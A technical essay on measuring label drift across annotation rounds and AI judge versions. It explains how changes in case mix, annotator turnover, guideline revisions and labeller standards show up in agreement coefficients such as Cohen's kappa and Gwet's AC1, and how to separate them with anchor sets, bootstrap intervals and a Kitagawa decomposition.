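# Measuring label drift across annotation rounds and model versions

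## What label drift is and what can be mistaken for it

Label drift is a change over time in the label that a given case would receive under an unchanged principle. A principle is a written rule or standard that a labeller, either a person (an annotator) or an AI model (a judge), applies to individual cases. For example, a company might check a few thousand chatbot replies against the principle "do not give personalised medical advice", then check a few thousand more six months later and find that the share marked as violations has risen from 18% to 30%. The chatbot may have started giving personalised advice more readily, or users may have begun to ask about their own prescriptions more often. Half the annotators may have left and been replaced by people who read "personalised" more broadly. The same annotators may have become stricter, either permanently or only for the week of the second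 round. Someone may have rewritten the guideline between rounds. Only some of these changes would be label drift, and the two percentages are equally consistent with all of them.

The difference matters because developers train models on such labels. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the usual method of training with human feedback, in which a model generates two responses to a prompt and human raters choose the one they prefer, by criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from an AI feedback model, which receives the prompt, both responses and a written principle for choosing between them. Developers train a preference model on these labels and human labels for helpfulness, then use it to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. If a developer replaces the feedback model with a newer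 one that applies the same principle differently, the training signal changes.

The literature uses terms for drift loosely. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) uses "data drift" for any slow change in the distribution of labels or in the features of the data, which would cover the whole rise from 18% to 30% whatever its cause. "Annotation drift" in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) is narrower but still includes changes within individual annotators, team replacements and changes in procedure. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) uses "manual labeling drift", links it to the task and the annotators' state of mind, and notes that earlier work on drifting data had not addressed it adequately.

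### An accounting identity

Sort the cases into kinds, x: questions about a dose, requests to interpret a blood test, general questions about a disease, and so on. Let Rₜ be the label rate in round t, that is, the share of labels that say "violation". Then

Rₜ = Σₓ mₜ(x) Σₐ wₜ(a | x) pₜ(violation | x, a)

Here mₜ(x) is the case mix, the distribution of kinds of case in the round. The weight wₜ(a | x) is the share of labels on cases of kind x that come from labeller a, and pₜ(violation | x, a) is the probability that labeller a marks a case of kind x as a violation. For each kind of case, the formula averages the labellers' violation rates, weighting each labeller by their share of the labels. It then averages over the kinds, weighting each by how common it was in the round.

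This equation is the law of total probability, so it holds whatever happened between the rounds and cannot by itself identify a cause. It does show that any explanation of a changed rate must involve a change in m, w or p. A later section uses this breakdown to divide up the rise from 18% to 30% numerically. Rₜ is distinct from prevalence, the share of cases that truly belong to a category, because labellers make mistakes.

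If the kinds are too broad, a change in the inputs can look like label drift. For example, "questions about a dose" might include both textbook queries and queries from patients about their own pills. If the patient queries become more common, p rises while m stays the same, even though no labeller has changed. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a crude rule tells cats from dogs by their tails. The rule is useless while every animal in the stream has a tail and becomes informative once tailless dogs arrive, so its accuracy changes although the rule stays the same. The paper distinguishes among drift in the inputs, a change in how the labellers work, and a change in the true label of the same input.

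### Changes in the cases

Researchers often change the case mix on purpose. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), the first round used random sampling, and 85% of the examples contained no stigma. For the second round, the researchers used a language model to find 350 texts likely to be stigmatising and kept 231 of them. For the fourth, they chose texts on which three AI models disagreed. More "stigma" labels in the later rounds would therefore not be evidence that the annotators had become stricter, and the researchers warn against using their label distribution to estimate prevalence.

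The direct remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases that labellers label again in later rounds, which keeps m fixed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a stricter definition for AI judges that score a product continuously. Its anchor set consists of held-out items with frozen human labels, drawn before monitoring starts, and the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen item at regular intervals. A falling score on the live stream may mean a worse product or a changed judge, and a team that guesses wrong either rolls back a good product or ships a real regression. The product cannot affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. The inference is weaker with human annotators. An anchor set fixes m for them too, but if the staff has changed, the effects of w and p still can't be separated.

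A change in the case mix can itself change how labellers judge. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked participants to act as ethics reviewers and judge 240 research proposals. After 96 proposals, the experimenters made unethical ones rarer for one group. That group began rejecting ambiguous proposals that it would have passed at the start, while a group with a stable mix did not change. In a simpler version with coloured dots, the effect persisted when the experimenters told participants to be consistent and paid them for doing so, and it reversed when the target colour became more common.

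A chatbot that improves could therefore make its own reviewers stricter about the borderline replies that remain. I would not count on that direction, though. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the finding with a large body of work on visual search, in which observers are less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), trained a small recurrent neural network on shifting sequences and found that it, too, favoured the category that had become common, although a network that small is poor evidence about a modern AI judge. An effect in either direction is label drift by the definition above, because the same proposal now gets a different verdict. The case mix is then the cause of the drift as well as a rival explanation for the changed rate.

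### Changes in the labellers

Annotator turnover, the replacement of some annotators by others between rounds, changes w, as does any change in how much each person labels. *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, had annotators accept or reject items with a swipe, and the rejection rate fell as sessions went on. Part of the fall came from a change in w, because the six annotators with 40 or more reviews rejected fewer items overall and made up a larger share of the labels late in a session. But each of the six also rejected fewer items after the 20th card than before it, which is a change in p. If each annotator's rate were as likely to rise as fall, all six would fall about once in 64 times. Six people is a small sample, but in this example the changes in w and p both lowered the rejection rate.

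Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, isolate the change in p formally by letting the distribution of the expert's answers for a given input depend on time while the distribution of the true label stays fixed. In a public set of human labels for small photographs, they found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They also cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A drop like that raises the label rate with no change in the patients, but it is drift within a labeller only if the same radiologists read at both hours. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the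 scoring of an American school examination in English literature and found that some raters changed in accuracy as the work progressed, while others changed in how they used the categories of the scale.

A batch effect is a temporary shift shared by items labelled together, caused by the conditions of labelling. It is also part of p, which can be split into the standard a labeller keeps returning to and a disturbance that is gone by the next batch. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had annotators mark passages as annoying. One annotator did so for 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, which is not the pattern a gradual change in the standard would produce. But two batches can't show whether the jump was temporary.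 The second batch also came after the researchers had analysed the first, which might have primed the annotator permanently. A third batch would be needed to see whether the rate fell back or stayed.

Some conditions last for as long as annotators use a tool. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that annotators who review a language model's suggestions often adopt them. Annotators applied one tag, for people's motives for vaccination, 4 times without suggestions and 19 times with them. A team that introduces such suggestions between two rounds changes p even though the principle, and possibly the staff, stay the same.

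### Changes in the guideline

Strictly, p depends on which version of the guideline is in force, and label drift is a change in p while that version stays the same. A deliberate revision of the guideline is not label drift, even if it has the same effect on the numbers. *PrionNER* (2026), a corpus of medical papers on prion disease, calls such revisions "guideline drift". Early practice left "died" and "death" unlabelled, but the final guideline has annotators mark both as complications. The count of complications would therefore rise between the two periods even if every annotator followed the instructions. Version control, which *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) prescribes, is an effective safeguard because it lets a reader trace any label to the rules under which the annotator gave it. A revision may still coincide with other changes.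 The stigma campaign, for example, introduced an explicit decision rule in its third round, between two changes in sampling.

Revision and drift are harder to tell apart when the labellers also revise the criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a study in which nine developers graded a language model's outputs. The developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. The paper calls both "criteria drift". Two developers began with a rule that the extracted names must be proper nouns and failed any output with an exception, but later wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Adding a criterion is a revision, whereas reading "proper nouns" more leniently without changing the wording is label drift. The paper expresses doubt that more time would have led the developers to settle on fixed criteria,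 since they were fitting their criteria to the outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how much of such drift is genuine and how much is a response to the particular outputs. In terms of the identity, this is partly a question of whether p changed for old cases or new kinds of case arrived.

A change in labels is not necessarily a fault. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges and observes that a legal rule gets its full meaning as courts apply it to varied cases and resolve its ambiguities. On that view, the later label may be the better interpretation of the principle.

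### Whose standard moved

Drift within a labeller is a change in pₜ(violation | x, a) for a fixed labeller a. The pool's standard for cases of kind x is the average of this probability over the labellers who did the work, Σₐ wₜ(a | x) pₜ(violation | x, a), and it can drift too. Turnover alone can change it, even if no labeller changes their mind, and it can stay the same while half the labellers grow stricter and half more lenient.

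For AI judges, whether an upgrade counts as turnover or as drift within a labeller depends on how "labeller" is defined. If each version is a separate labeller, an upgrade is complete turnover, and no labeller has drifted. If the judge is a role filled by successive versions, the same upgrade is drift within the labeller. The total change in labels is the same either way. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat a version as a measuring instrument and attribute any difference in scores on a fixed set of cases to the instrument.

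Whether an observed change is genuine drift therefore depends on what one wants to know. A developer who trains a model on the labels should care about the whole pool's standard, including changes caused by turnover, because the model learns from the labels regardless of who gave them. A supervisor deciding whether to retrain the existing annotators needs to measure drift within those annotators, separately from the effects of turnover. For someone who only wants to know whether the chatbot has begun to give more personal medical advice, turnover and drift within annotators are both sources of error.

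Random inconsistency must also be separated from drift. Suppose an annotator has a 0.3 probability of marking a certain borderline reply as a violation, and labels it twice, independently. The two labels will differ 42% of the time even though nothing has changed, with switches into and out of "violation" equally common at 21% each. If the probability rises to 0.5 by the second occasion, the labels will differ 50% of the time, only slightly more than before, but 35% will be switches in and 15% switches out. That imbalance indicates a directional shift. In the study of annoying passages, one annotator who was given hidden repeats of earlier items kept 61 of 80 labels, with three switches into "annoying" and four out.

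The test-retest floor is how much labellers disagree with their own earlier labels when nothing has changed, and it can be high. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared people's labels for social influence in texts before and after an annotation campaign and found a mean self-agreement of 0.442, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance (the next section explains such coefficients). The campaign may have taught the annotators something, so this figure is not a pure floor. An overall rate can also conceal directional shifts that cancel out, such as when a judge becomes stricter about doses and more lenient about blood tests. For a related reason, Zhang and Yang separate changes in the level of a judge's scores from changes in how it ranks the cases.

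Labels can stay the same across rounds and still be wrong. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, tested nine language models on five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text. Models did better when their own account of the concept was close to the dataset's definition. Improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the initial errors, and the models' confidence was about the same whether or not the definition suited the task. A judge with its own fixed notion of "personalised" could misapply the principle the same way in every round, and an anchor set without trusted labels would show no drift. People who try to be consistent can also produce stable but wrong labels. One of the nine developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave an output a bad grade to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad.

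## Theory: what agreement coefficients show and miss

Annotation teams usually check their work by having two or more annotators label some of the same cases and calculating how often they agree. They usually report this as an agreement coefficient, which is 1 when the labels always match and 0 when they match only as often as chance would produce. A fall in prevalence can lower a team's coefficient from 0.64 in one round to 0.25 in the next even if every annotator keeps the same standard, so such a drop doesn't by itself show that annotators have begun to apply the principle differently. The coefficient can also stay the same when all the annotators change their standard in the same way.

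### Six coefficients and their models of chance

Percent agreement, or observed agreement, is the share of cases on which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, it is the share of annotator pairs that agree on each case, averaged over all cases. For example, if five annotators split three to two on a case, four of the ten pairs agree, so the case counts as 0.4.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why agreement percentages from different studies are not comparable. First, two people who label at random agree on half the cases if there are two equally likely categories, but on only a third if there are three. Second, when one of two categories covers 95% of cases, two people who assign labels at random in that proportion agree on 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would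 be worse than chance.

The other five coefficients correct for chance with one formula:

coefficient = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. Klein (2018) points out in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* that the coefficients differ mainly in how they define pₑ. Each definition is a model of how annotators would assign labels if they ignored the cases.

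Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two annotators. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews his model of chance agreement, in which the annotators label independently and each keeps their own label frequencies. An annotator who marks 30% of cases as violations would still mark 30% under this model, but at random. Fleiss' kappa allows any number of annotators, and in its chance model they all draw labels from one pooled distribution. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa.

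Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered categories, Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn without replacement from the pool of all labels will differ. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which used AI judges to compare machine-written literature surveys, notes that alpha and Fleiss' kappa nearly coincide when every case has the same number of labels. Alpha is more useful when the numbers differ, as they do when each annotator sees only some of the cases.

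In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that chance agreement requires at least one annotator to guess. With two categories, a guess produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe which labels are guesses, so Gwet estimates how common they are from how evenly the labels divide. If f is the pooled share of "violation" labels, the estimate is 4f(1 − f), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Half of that, 2f(1 − f), is the chance agreement in the coefficient AC1.

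Randolph's free-marginal kappa has the simplest model of chance agreement, in which all q categories are equally likely. For two annotators, it equals the coefficient S from the 1950s, and with two categories it reduces to 2pₒ − 1. Artstein and Poesio object that adding a category nobody uses raises the value. With an observed agreement of 0.70, an unused third category would raise kappa from 0.40 to 0.55.

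The table below applies the coefficients to an example from Artstein and Poesio, in which two annotators label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, and disagree on the other 30 utterances. One annotator uses "statement" 40 times and the other 30 times. In the formulas, f₁(k) and f₂(k) are the shares of each annotator's labels in category k, f(k) is the pooled share, and n(k) is the number of labels in category k, out of n in total.

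| Coefficient | Chance agreement, pₑ | Model of chance | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | none | none | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | Σₖ f₁(k) f₂(k) | Each annotator draws labels from their own distribution | 0.35 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Σₖ f(k)² | All annotators draw from the pooled distribution | 0.34 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Σₖ n(k)(n(k) − 1) / n(n − 1) | Pairs of labels come from the pool without replacement | 0.34 |
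| Gwet's AC1 | Σₖ f(k)(1 − f(k)) / (q − 1) | Annotators guess on some cases, more often when labels divide evenly | 0.45 |
| Randolph's kappa | 1/q | All categories are equally likely | 0.40 |

### When prevalence falls and nobody changes

Suppose two annotators check chatbot replies for personalised medical advice. Each marks 90% of true violations (a sensitivity of 0.9) and clears 90% of compliant replies (a specificity of 0.9). Their errors are independent given a reply's true status. In the first round, half the replies are violations. By the second, the chatbot has improved and only 5% are.

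In both rounds, the annotators agree on a reply when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for any reply, whether or not it is a violation. Out of 1,000 replies in the first round, both annotators mark 410 as violations, both clear 410, and they disagree on 180. In the second round, both mark 50, both clear 770, and they again disagree on 180.

But each annotator's rate of "violation" labels falls from 50% to 14%, which changes the chance term. For Cohen's kappa, pₑ rises from 0.50 to 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.759, so kappa falls from 0.64 to (0.82 − 0.759)/(1 − 0.759), or about 0.25. For AC1, pₑ falls from 0.50 to 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.241, so the coefficient rises from 0.64 to about 0.76. Randolph's kappa stays at 0.64. A manager would conclude that agreement had fallen, risen or stayed the same depending on the coefficient, even though neither annotator's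 standard had changed.

Gwet derives a general equation for this effect. When both annotators have the same sensitivity and specificity, s, and the prevalence is v, it simplifies to

kappa = (2s − 1)² v(1 − v) / [(2s − 1)² v(1 − v) + s(1 − s)]

The term v(1 − v) measures how much the cases truly differ, and s(1 − s) measures the noise in one annotator's labels. Kappa is therefore the share of the variation in the labels that comes from true differences between cases. As prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, v(1 − v) drops from 0.25 to 0.0475 while the noise stays at 0.09.

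The rise in AC1 is an artefact even by Gwet's own definition of reliability. In Gwet's model, an annotator who is right 90% of the time knows the answer in 80% of cases and guesses in the rest. True reliability, which excludes every agreement that involves a guess, is therefore 0.78 in both rounds. AC1 rises because it underestimates this value considerably at a prevalence of 50% but only slightly at 5%.

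Percent agreement and Randolph's kappa stay constant only because sensitivity equals specificity. If the annotators catch 70% of violations but clear 90% of compliant replies, they agree on 58% of the violations and 82% of the compliant replies. Overall agreement then rises as violations become rarer, because a larger share of the replies are compliant and the annotators agree on those more often.

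| | Sensitivity 0.9, prevalence 50% | Sensitivity 0.9, prevalence 5% | Sensitivity 0.7, prevalence 50% | Sensitivity 0.7, prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Specificity is 0.9 throughout. The two annotators have the same label frequencies, so Fleiss' kappa matches Cohen's kappa here, as does Krippendorff's alpha in a large sample.

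*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports an extreme case of this effect. The study tested 21 language models as judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. One benchmark, RewardBench, consists of pairs of responses, one of which is known to be better, and its standard loading script always puts the better response in position A. Because the correct label is always "A", observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of cases in which the judge answers "A", so kappa is 0 however good the judge is. When the researchers randomised the positions, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

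### A defect of kappa or a fact about rare categories

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa should fall in such cases. Gwet considers it a defect and gives an example in which two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait. They agree on 118 people, or 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03 and Cohen's kappa is −0.02. AC1 is 0.94, much closer to what most people would expect. Gwet argues that pi and kappa treat every label as a possible guess, even though raters who agree this often can't be guessing much.

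Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion from a real case in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or communities, and all three agreed on 84% of the trials. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. They suggest that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

But the same two tables can support kappa. In Gwet's example, the raters agreed on 118 people, and every time they agreed that the trait was present. One rater found it absent in two people and the other in five others. Two raters who wrote "present" almost every time without looking could have produced much the same table, so the data contain no evidence that either rater can recognise a person without the trait. In the study of clinical trials, one evaluator chose "community" four times, another never and the third six times.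 Those totals and the 84% imply that two evaluators agreed on "community" for only one trial. A figure of 0.88 would badly mislead anyone who needed to find the community-randomised trials.

The annotators of the chatbot replies have a milder form of this problem. When one of them marked a violation, the other did too 82% of the time in the first round, but only 36% of the time in the second. The share of "violation" labels that were correct fell from 90% to 32%, because false alarms among the 950 compliant replies in the second round outnumbered the true violations found. The drop in kappa therefore correctly indicates to a developer that these labels are less reliable for training a model.

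So kappa shows how well a set of labels separates the cases in that set, but it is a poor measure of the annotators because it changes with the cases. AC1 also changes with the cases, in the opposite direction in this example. For comparing rounds, the full table of how often each pair of labels occurred is more useful than any of the coefficients, because a reader can use it to calculate all of them and each annotator's label rate. With more than two categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises calculating kappa separately for each category, so that agreement on a common category does not hide disagreement on a rare one.

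Researchers who work with AI judges often report several coefficients. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives percent agreement alongside alpha and kappa, because on some safety criteria nearly every label is "no" and the corrected values become unstable. The gap between the two kinds of figure is easy to misinterpret, though. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that any published pair of values implies:

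pₑ = (pₒ − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with an agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to one rating category dominating. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.51. If there were only two categories, an even split would produce almost the same value.

The same check casts doubt on the main finding of Norman and colleagues, that raw agreement overstates judges' ability by 34 to 41 percentage points on the benchmark MT-Bench. Their best judge there, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 84.9% of the time with a kappa of 0.511, which implies chance agreement of 0.69. But Norman and colleagues describe the benchmark's three labels (A, B and tie) as balanced, which would put chance agreement near one third and kappa near 0.77. Probably the match rate leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie and kappa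 includes them, so the two figures describe different sets of cases. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap between raw agreement and kappa was about 10 points, close to the 9 expected if two labels are evenly split.

### When all the annotators move together

Within-round agreement compares annotators with each other at one time, so it cannot detect a shift they all share. This limitation is more basic than its sensitivity to prevalence.

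Suppose a set of 1,000 replies contains 350 clear violations, 350 clearly compliant replies and 300 borderline ones. In the first round, the team's shared standard is to pass borderline replies. In the second, it is to mark them as violations, although the written principle has not changed. In each round, each annotator independently departs from that round's standard on 10% of the replies in each category.

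Any two annotators still agree on 82% of replies in both rounds. The label rate rises from 38% to 62%, but kappa is 0.62 both times because it depends on how uneven the labels are, not on which label is more common. AC1 stays at 0.66 and Randolph's kappa at 0.64. The standard has reversed for almost a third of the replies without changing any of the coefficients. If the second round had used new replies, the label rate could also have risen because the chatbot was breaking the rule more often.

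The change appears when annotators label the same replies in both rounds. First-round and second-round labels match on only 63% of replies, against the 82% expected if nothing had changed. About 306 replies per 1,000 switch into "violation" and 66 switch out. Detecting the change requires an anchor set, or at least cases in each round that are known to be equivalent. Later sections cover tests for an imbalance between switches in and out, the effect of how a team samples the cases it re-labels, and a version of kappa for comparing two separate pools of annotators.

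The choice of coefficient also has some effect on that comparison. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each round's own label frequencies, while Scott's pi uses pooled frequencies. When the rates differ between rounds, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is lower, so its score is higher for the same observed agreement. In the example, Cohen's kappa is 0.30 and Scott's pi is 0.26.

*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) compared a human reviewer's decisions about which papers to include with two sets of decisions by AI models. Both sets matched the human on 48 of 53 papers, but the set whose inclusion rate was further from the human's had the higher kappa (0.79 versus 0.78). A coefficient with pooled frequencies is the better choice for detecting a difference in label rates.

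Shared shifts are plausible. In the ethics-review experiment by Levari and colleagues, a change in the mix of cases made one group of participants stricter. A training session or an example from a supervisor could do the same to a whole team. Artstein and Poesio point out that good agreement cannot establish validity, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

With AI judges, agreement between repeated runs is particularly weak evidence. Norman and colleagues measured how consistently each judge repeated its verdicts and how far its choices between the first and second positions departed from an even split. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs on MT-Bench. It also had the strongest position bias, choosing one position about 69% of the time when the better response was equally likely to be in either. A judge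 that always favours the same position will give almost identical verdicts on every run. The researchers ran all their tests within five weeks and did not measure drift, but a new version of a judge could likewise be as consistent with itself as the old one while applying a different standard.

Agreement among several AI judges has the same limitation. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* states that kappa between models measures their consistency, not their accuracy. If a developer replaced a whole panel of judges with newer models trained on similar data, the new judges might agree with each other as much as the old ones did while being uniformly stricter.

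### Ordered scales

Many labels are scores, such as a severity rating from 1 to 5, and a disagreement between 4 and 5 is less serious than one between 1 and 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended kappa to give partial credit for near misses. In terms of disagreement, the weighted coefficient is

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ d(j, k) p(j, k) / Σ d(j, k) f₁(j) f₂(k)

where p(j, k) is the share of cases that one annotator scores j and the other k, and d(j, k) is the penalty for that combination. Linear weights use the distance |j − k|, and quadratic weights use its square. A four-point disagreement therefore counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement with linear weights and sixteen times as much with quadratic ones. Krippendorff's alpha takes a distance in the same way, and the R package *krippendorffsalpha* provides distances for nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. Gwet's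 version for ordered categories is AC2.

Weighted kappa can conceal drift. Suppose a judge gives the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often in the first round, then scores every case exactly one point higher in the second. Unweighted kappa between the rounds is −0.23, linear weighted kappa is 0.33, and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Quadratic weighted kappa is high because the penalty for a uniform one-point shift is small compared with the average penalty under random pairing. Reports of a weighted coefficient should therefore always include the average signed difference between rounds, which is one point here.

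Weighting does not remove the prevalence effect either. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), raters scored the quality of legal issues that a system had extracted from court decisions. On the form of the summaries, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but linear and quadratic weighted kappa were both −0.11. With 28 issues, 78.6% means 22 matches and six one-point differences. If all 22 matches were on one score, and one rater gave the same adjacent score four times and the other gave it twice, both kappas would be −0.11. Linear and quadratic kappa are equal whenever raters use only two adjacent scores, because every disagreement is then the same size.

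The values were 0.64 and 0.74 for the use of legal language, a dimension where the scores varied more. The difference between the dimensions may have had little to do with how carefully the raters judged each one.

### Intervals for a difference between rounds

A coefficient from a few hundred cases is an estimate, and so is the difference between two of them. Comparing rounds therefore requires a confidence interval for the difference itself. Checking whether the two coefficients' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because they can overlap even when the difference is clear, especially if both rounds used the same cases.

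A bootstrap, which approximates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, provides one for any of these coefficients:

1. If both rounds labelled the same cases, draw cases at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original. Keep all of a case's labels, from both rounds, each time it comes up.
2. Calculate the coefficient for each round in the new sample, and subtract one from the other.
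3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% interval.

If the rounds used different cases, each round needs its own draw. Either way, the unit drawn is the case, not the label, because all the labels on a reply are affected by that reply's difficulty. Five annotators on 400 replies produce 2,000 labels, but treating these as independent would make the interval much too narrow. If the replies come in groups, such as several from one conversation, the unit should be the conversation. Gwet's jackknife, a related method for estimating the variance of a single coefficient, likewise leaves out one case at a time with all its ratings.

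Resampling only the cases treats the annotators as fixed, which is appropriate for questions about these particular people or this version of a judge. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, notes that existing variance formulas accounted for the sampling of subjects but not of raters. If a team has replaced half its annotators and wants to draw conclusions about its recruitment or training, it needs to account for both. It can do this by resampling annotators as well as cases, though with four or five annotators per round the confidence interval will be wide and approximate.

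Rare categories also make the variance of kappa hard to estimate from a small sample. Gwet simulated pairs of raters at a prevalence of 95%. With 20 cases, the true variance of kappa was about 0.15, but the formula gave 0.03 on average. With 100 cases, the two were nearly equal. Bootstrapping a small set is also unreliable, because some resamples will contain no examples of the rare label, which leaves kappa undefined.

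A narrow interval around a fall in kappa does not show that the annotators have changed. If the two annotators in the earlier example label 1,000 new replies in each round, the expected fall in kappa is 0.39, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.29 to 0.48. This is overwhelming evidence that kappa fell, even though the annotators did not change. The interval accounts for chance in which replies were sampled, but the fall comes from a real difference in prevalence between the rounds, and labeling more replies would not remove it.

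### Why verbal cut-offs do not transfer

Researchers often translate coefficients into words. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed calling values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Fleiss called anything above 0.75 "excellent". The two annotators' kappa falls from "substantial" to "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, while their AC1 becomes "excellent" on Fleiss's.

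Even within one annotation round, the verbal label for agreement depends on the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses, which the Landis and Koch scale labels "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* concludes that this scale is inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 and kappa are not comparable.

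A pooled coefficient can also change because the mix of criteria changes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority vote of three AI judges on whether chatbots had responded safely to users showing signs of psychosis. The vote's kappa with a human consensus was 0.74, which the paper calls substantial, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 (whether the chatbot had embellished the user's beliefs) to 0.97 (whether it had failed to refer the user to help). If a later round had a different balance of criteria, the pooled kappa could fall outside the "substantial" range even if the judges applied each criterion in the same way.

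A more defensible benchmark for a later round is the agreement coefficient that the annotators would produce on that round's cases if their labeling had not changed. In the chatbot example, this is a kappa of 0.25, so a kappa of 0.64 would be surprising. Calculating the benchmark requires some cases with trusted labels, which are used to estimate prevalence and the annotators' earlier sensitivity and specificity.

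## Theory: dividing a change in labels into its sources

When a violation rate rises from 18% to 30%, as in the chatbot example, the accounting identity limits the possible sources to the case mix, the division of work among labellers, and how each labeller treats a given kind of case. Decomposition methods estimate how many of the 12 percentage points came from each source. Most of these methods come from demography, which has a similar problem. One town can have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older or because people of the same age die more often there.

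### The Kitagawa decomposition

Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method in 1955. Suppose a team has sorted the replies in both rounds into easy and borderline ones. In round 1, 80% of the replies are easy, and annotators mark 10% of the easy replies and 50% of the borderline ones as violations. In round 2, 60% of the replies are easy, and annotators still mark 10% of the easy replies but 60% of the borderline ones.

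Let qₜ(x) be the share of cases of kind x that the whole pool of annotators marks as violations in round t, and let a bar denote the average of the two rounds. Then

R₂ − R₁ = Σₓ q̄(x) [m₂(x) − m₁(x)] + Σₓ m̄(x) [q₂(x) − q₁(x)]

The first sum, the case-mix part, multiplies the change in each kind's share of the cases by that kind's average violation rate. The second sum, the labelling part, multiplies the change in each kind's violation rate by that kind's average share of the cases.

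| Kind of reply | Share of cases, rounds 1 and 2 | Violation rate, rounds 1 and 2 | Case-mix part (points) | Labelling part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80%, 60% | 10%, 10% | 0.10 × (−20) = −2 | 0.70 × 0 = 0 |
| Borderline | 20%, 40% | 50%, 60% | 0.55 × 20 = 11 | 0.30 × 10 = 3 |
| All | 100%, 100% | 18%, 30% | 9 | 3 |

So 9 of the 12 points come from the case mix and 3 from changed labelling within categories.

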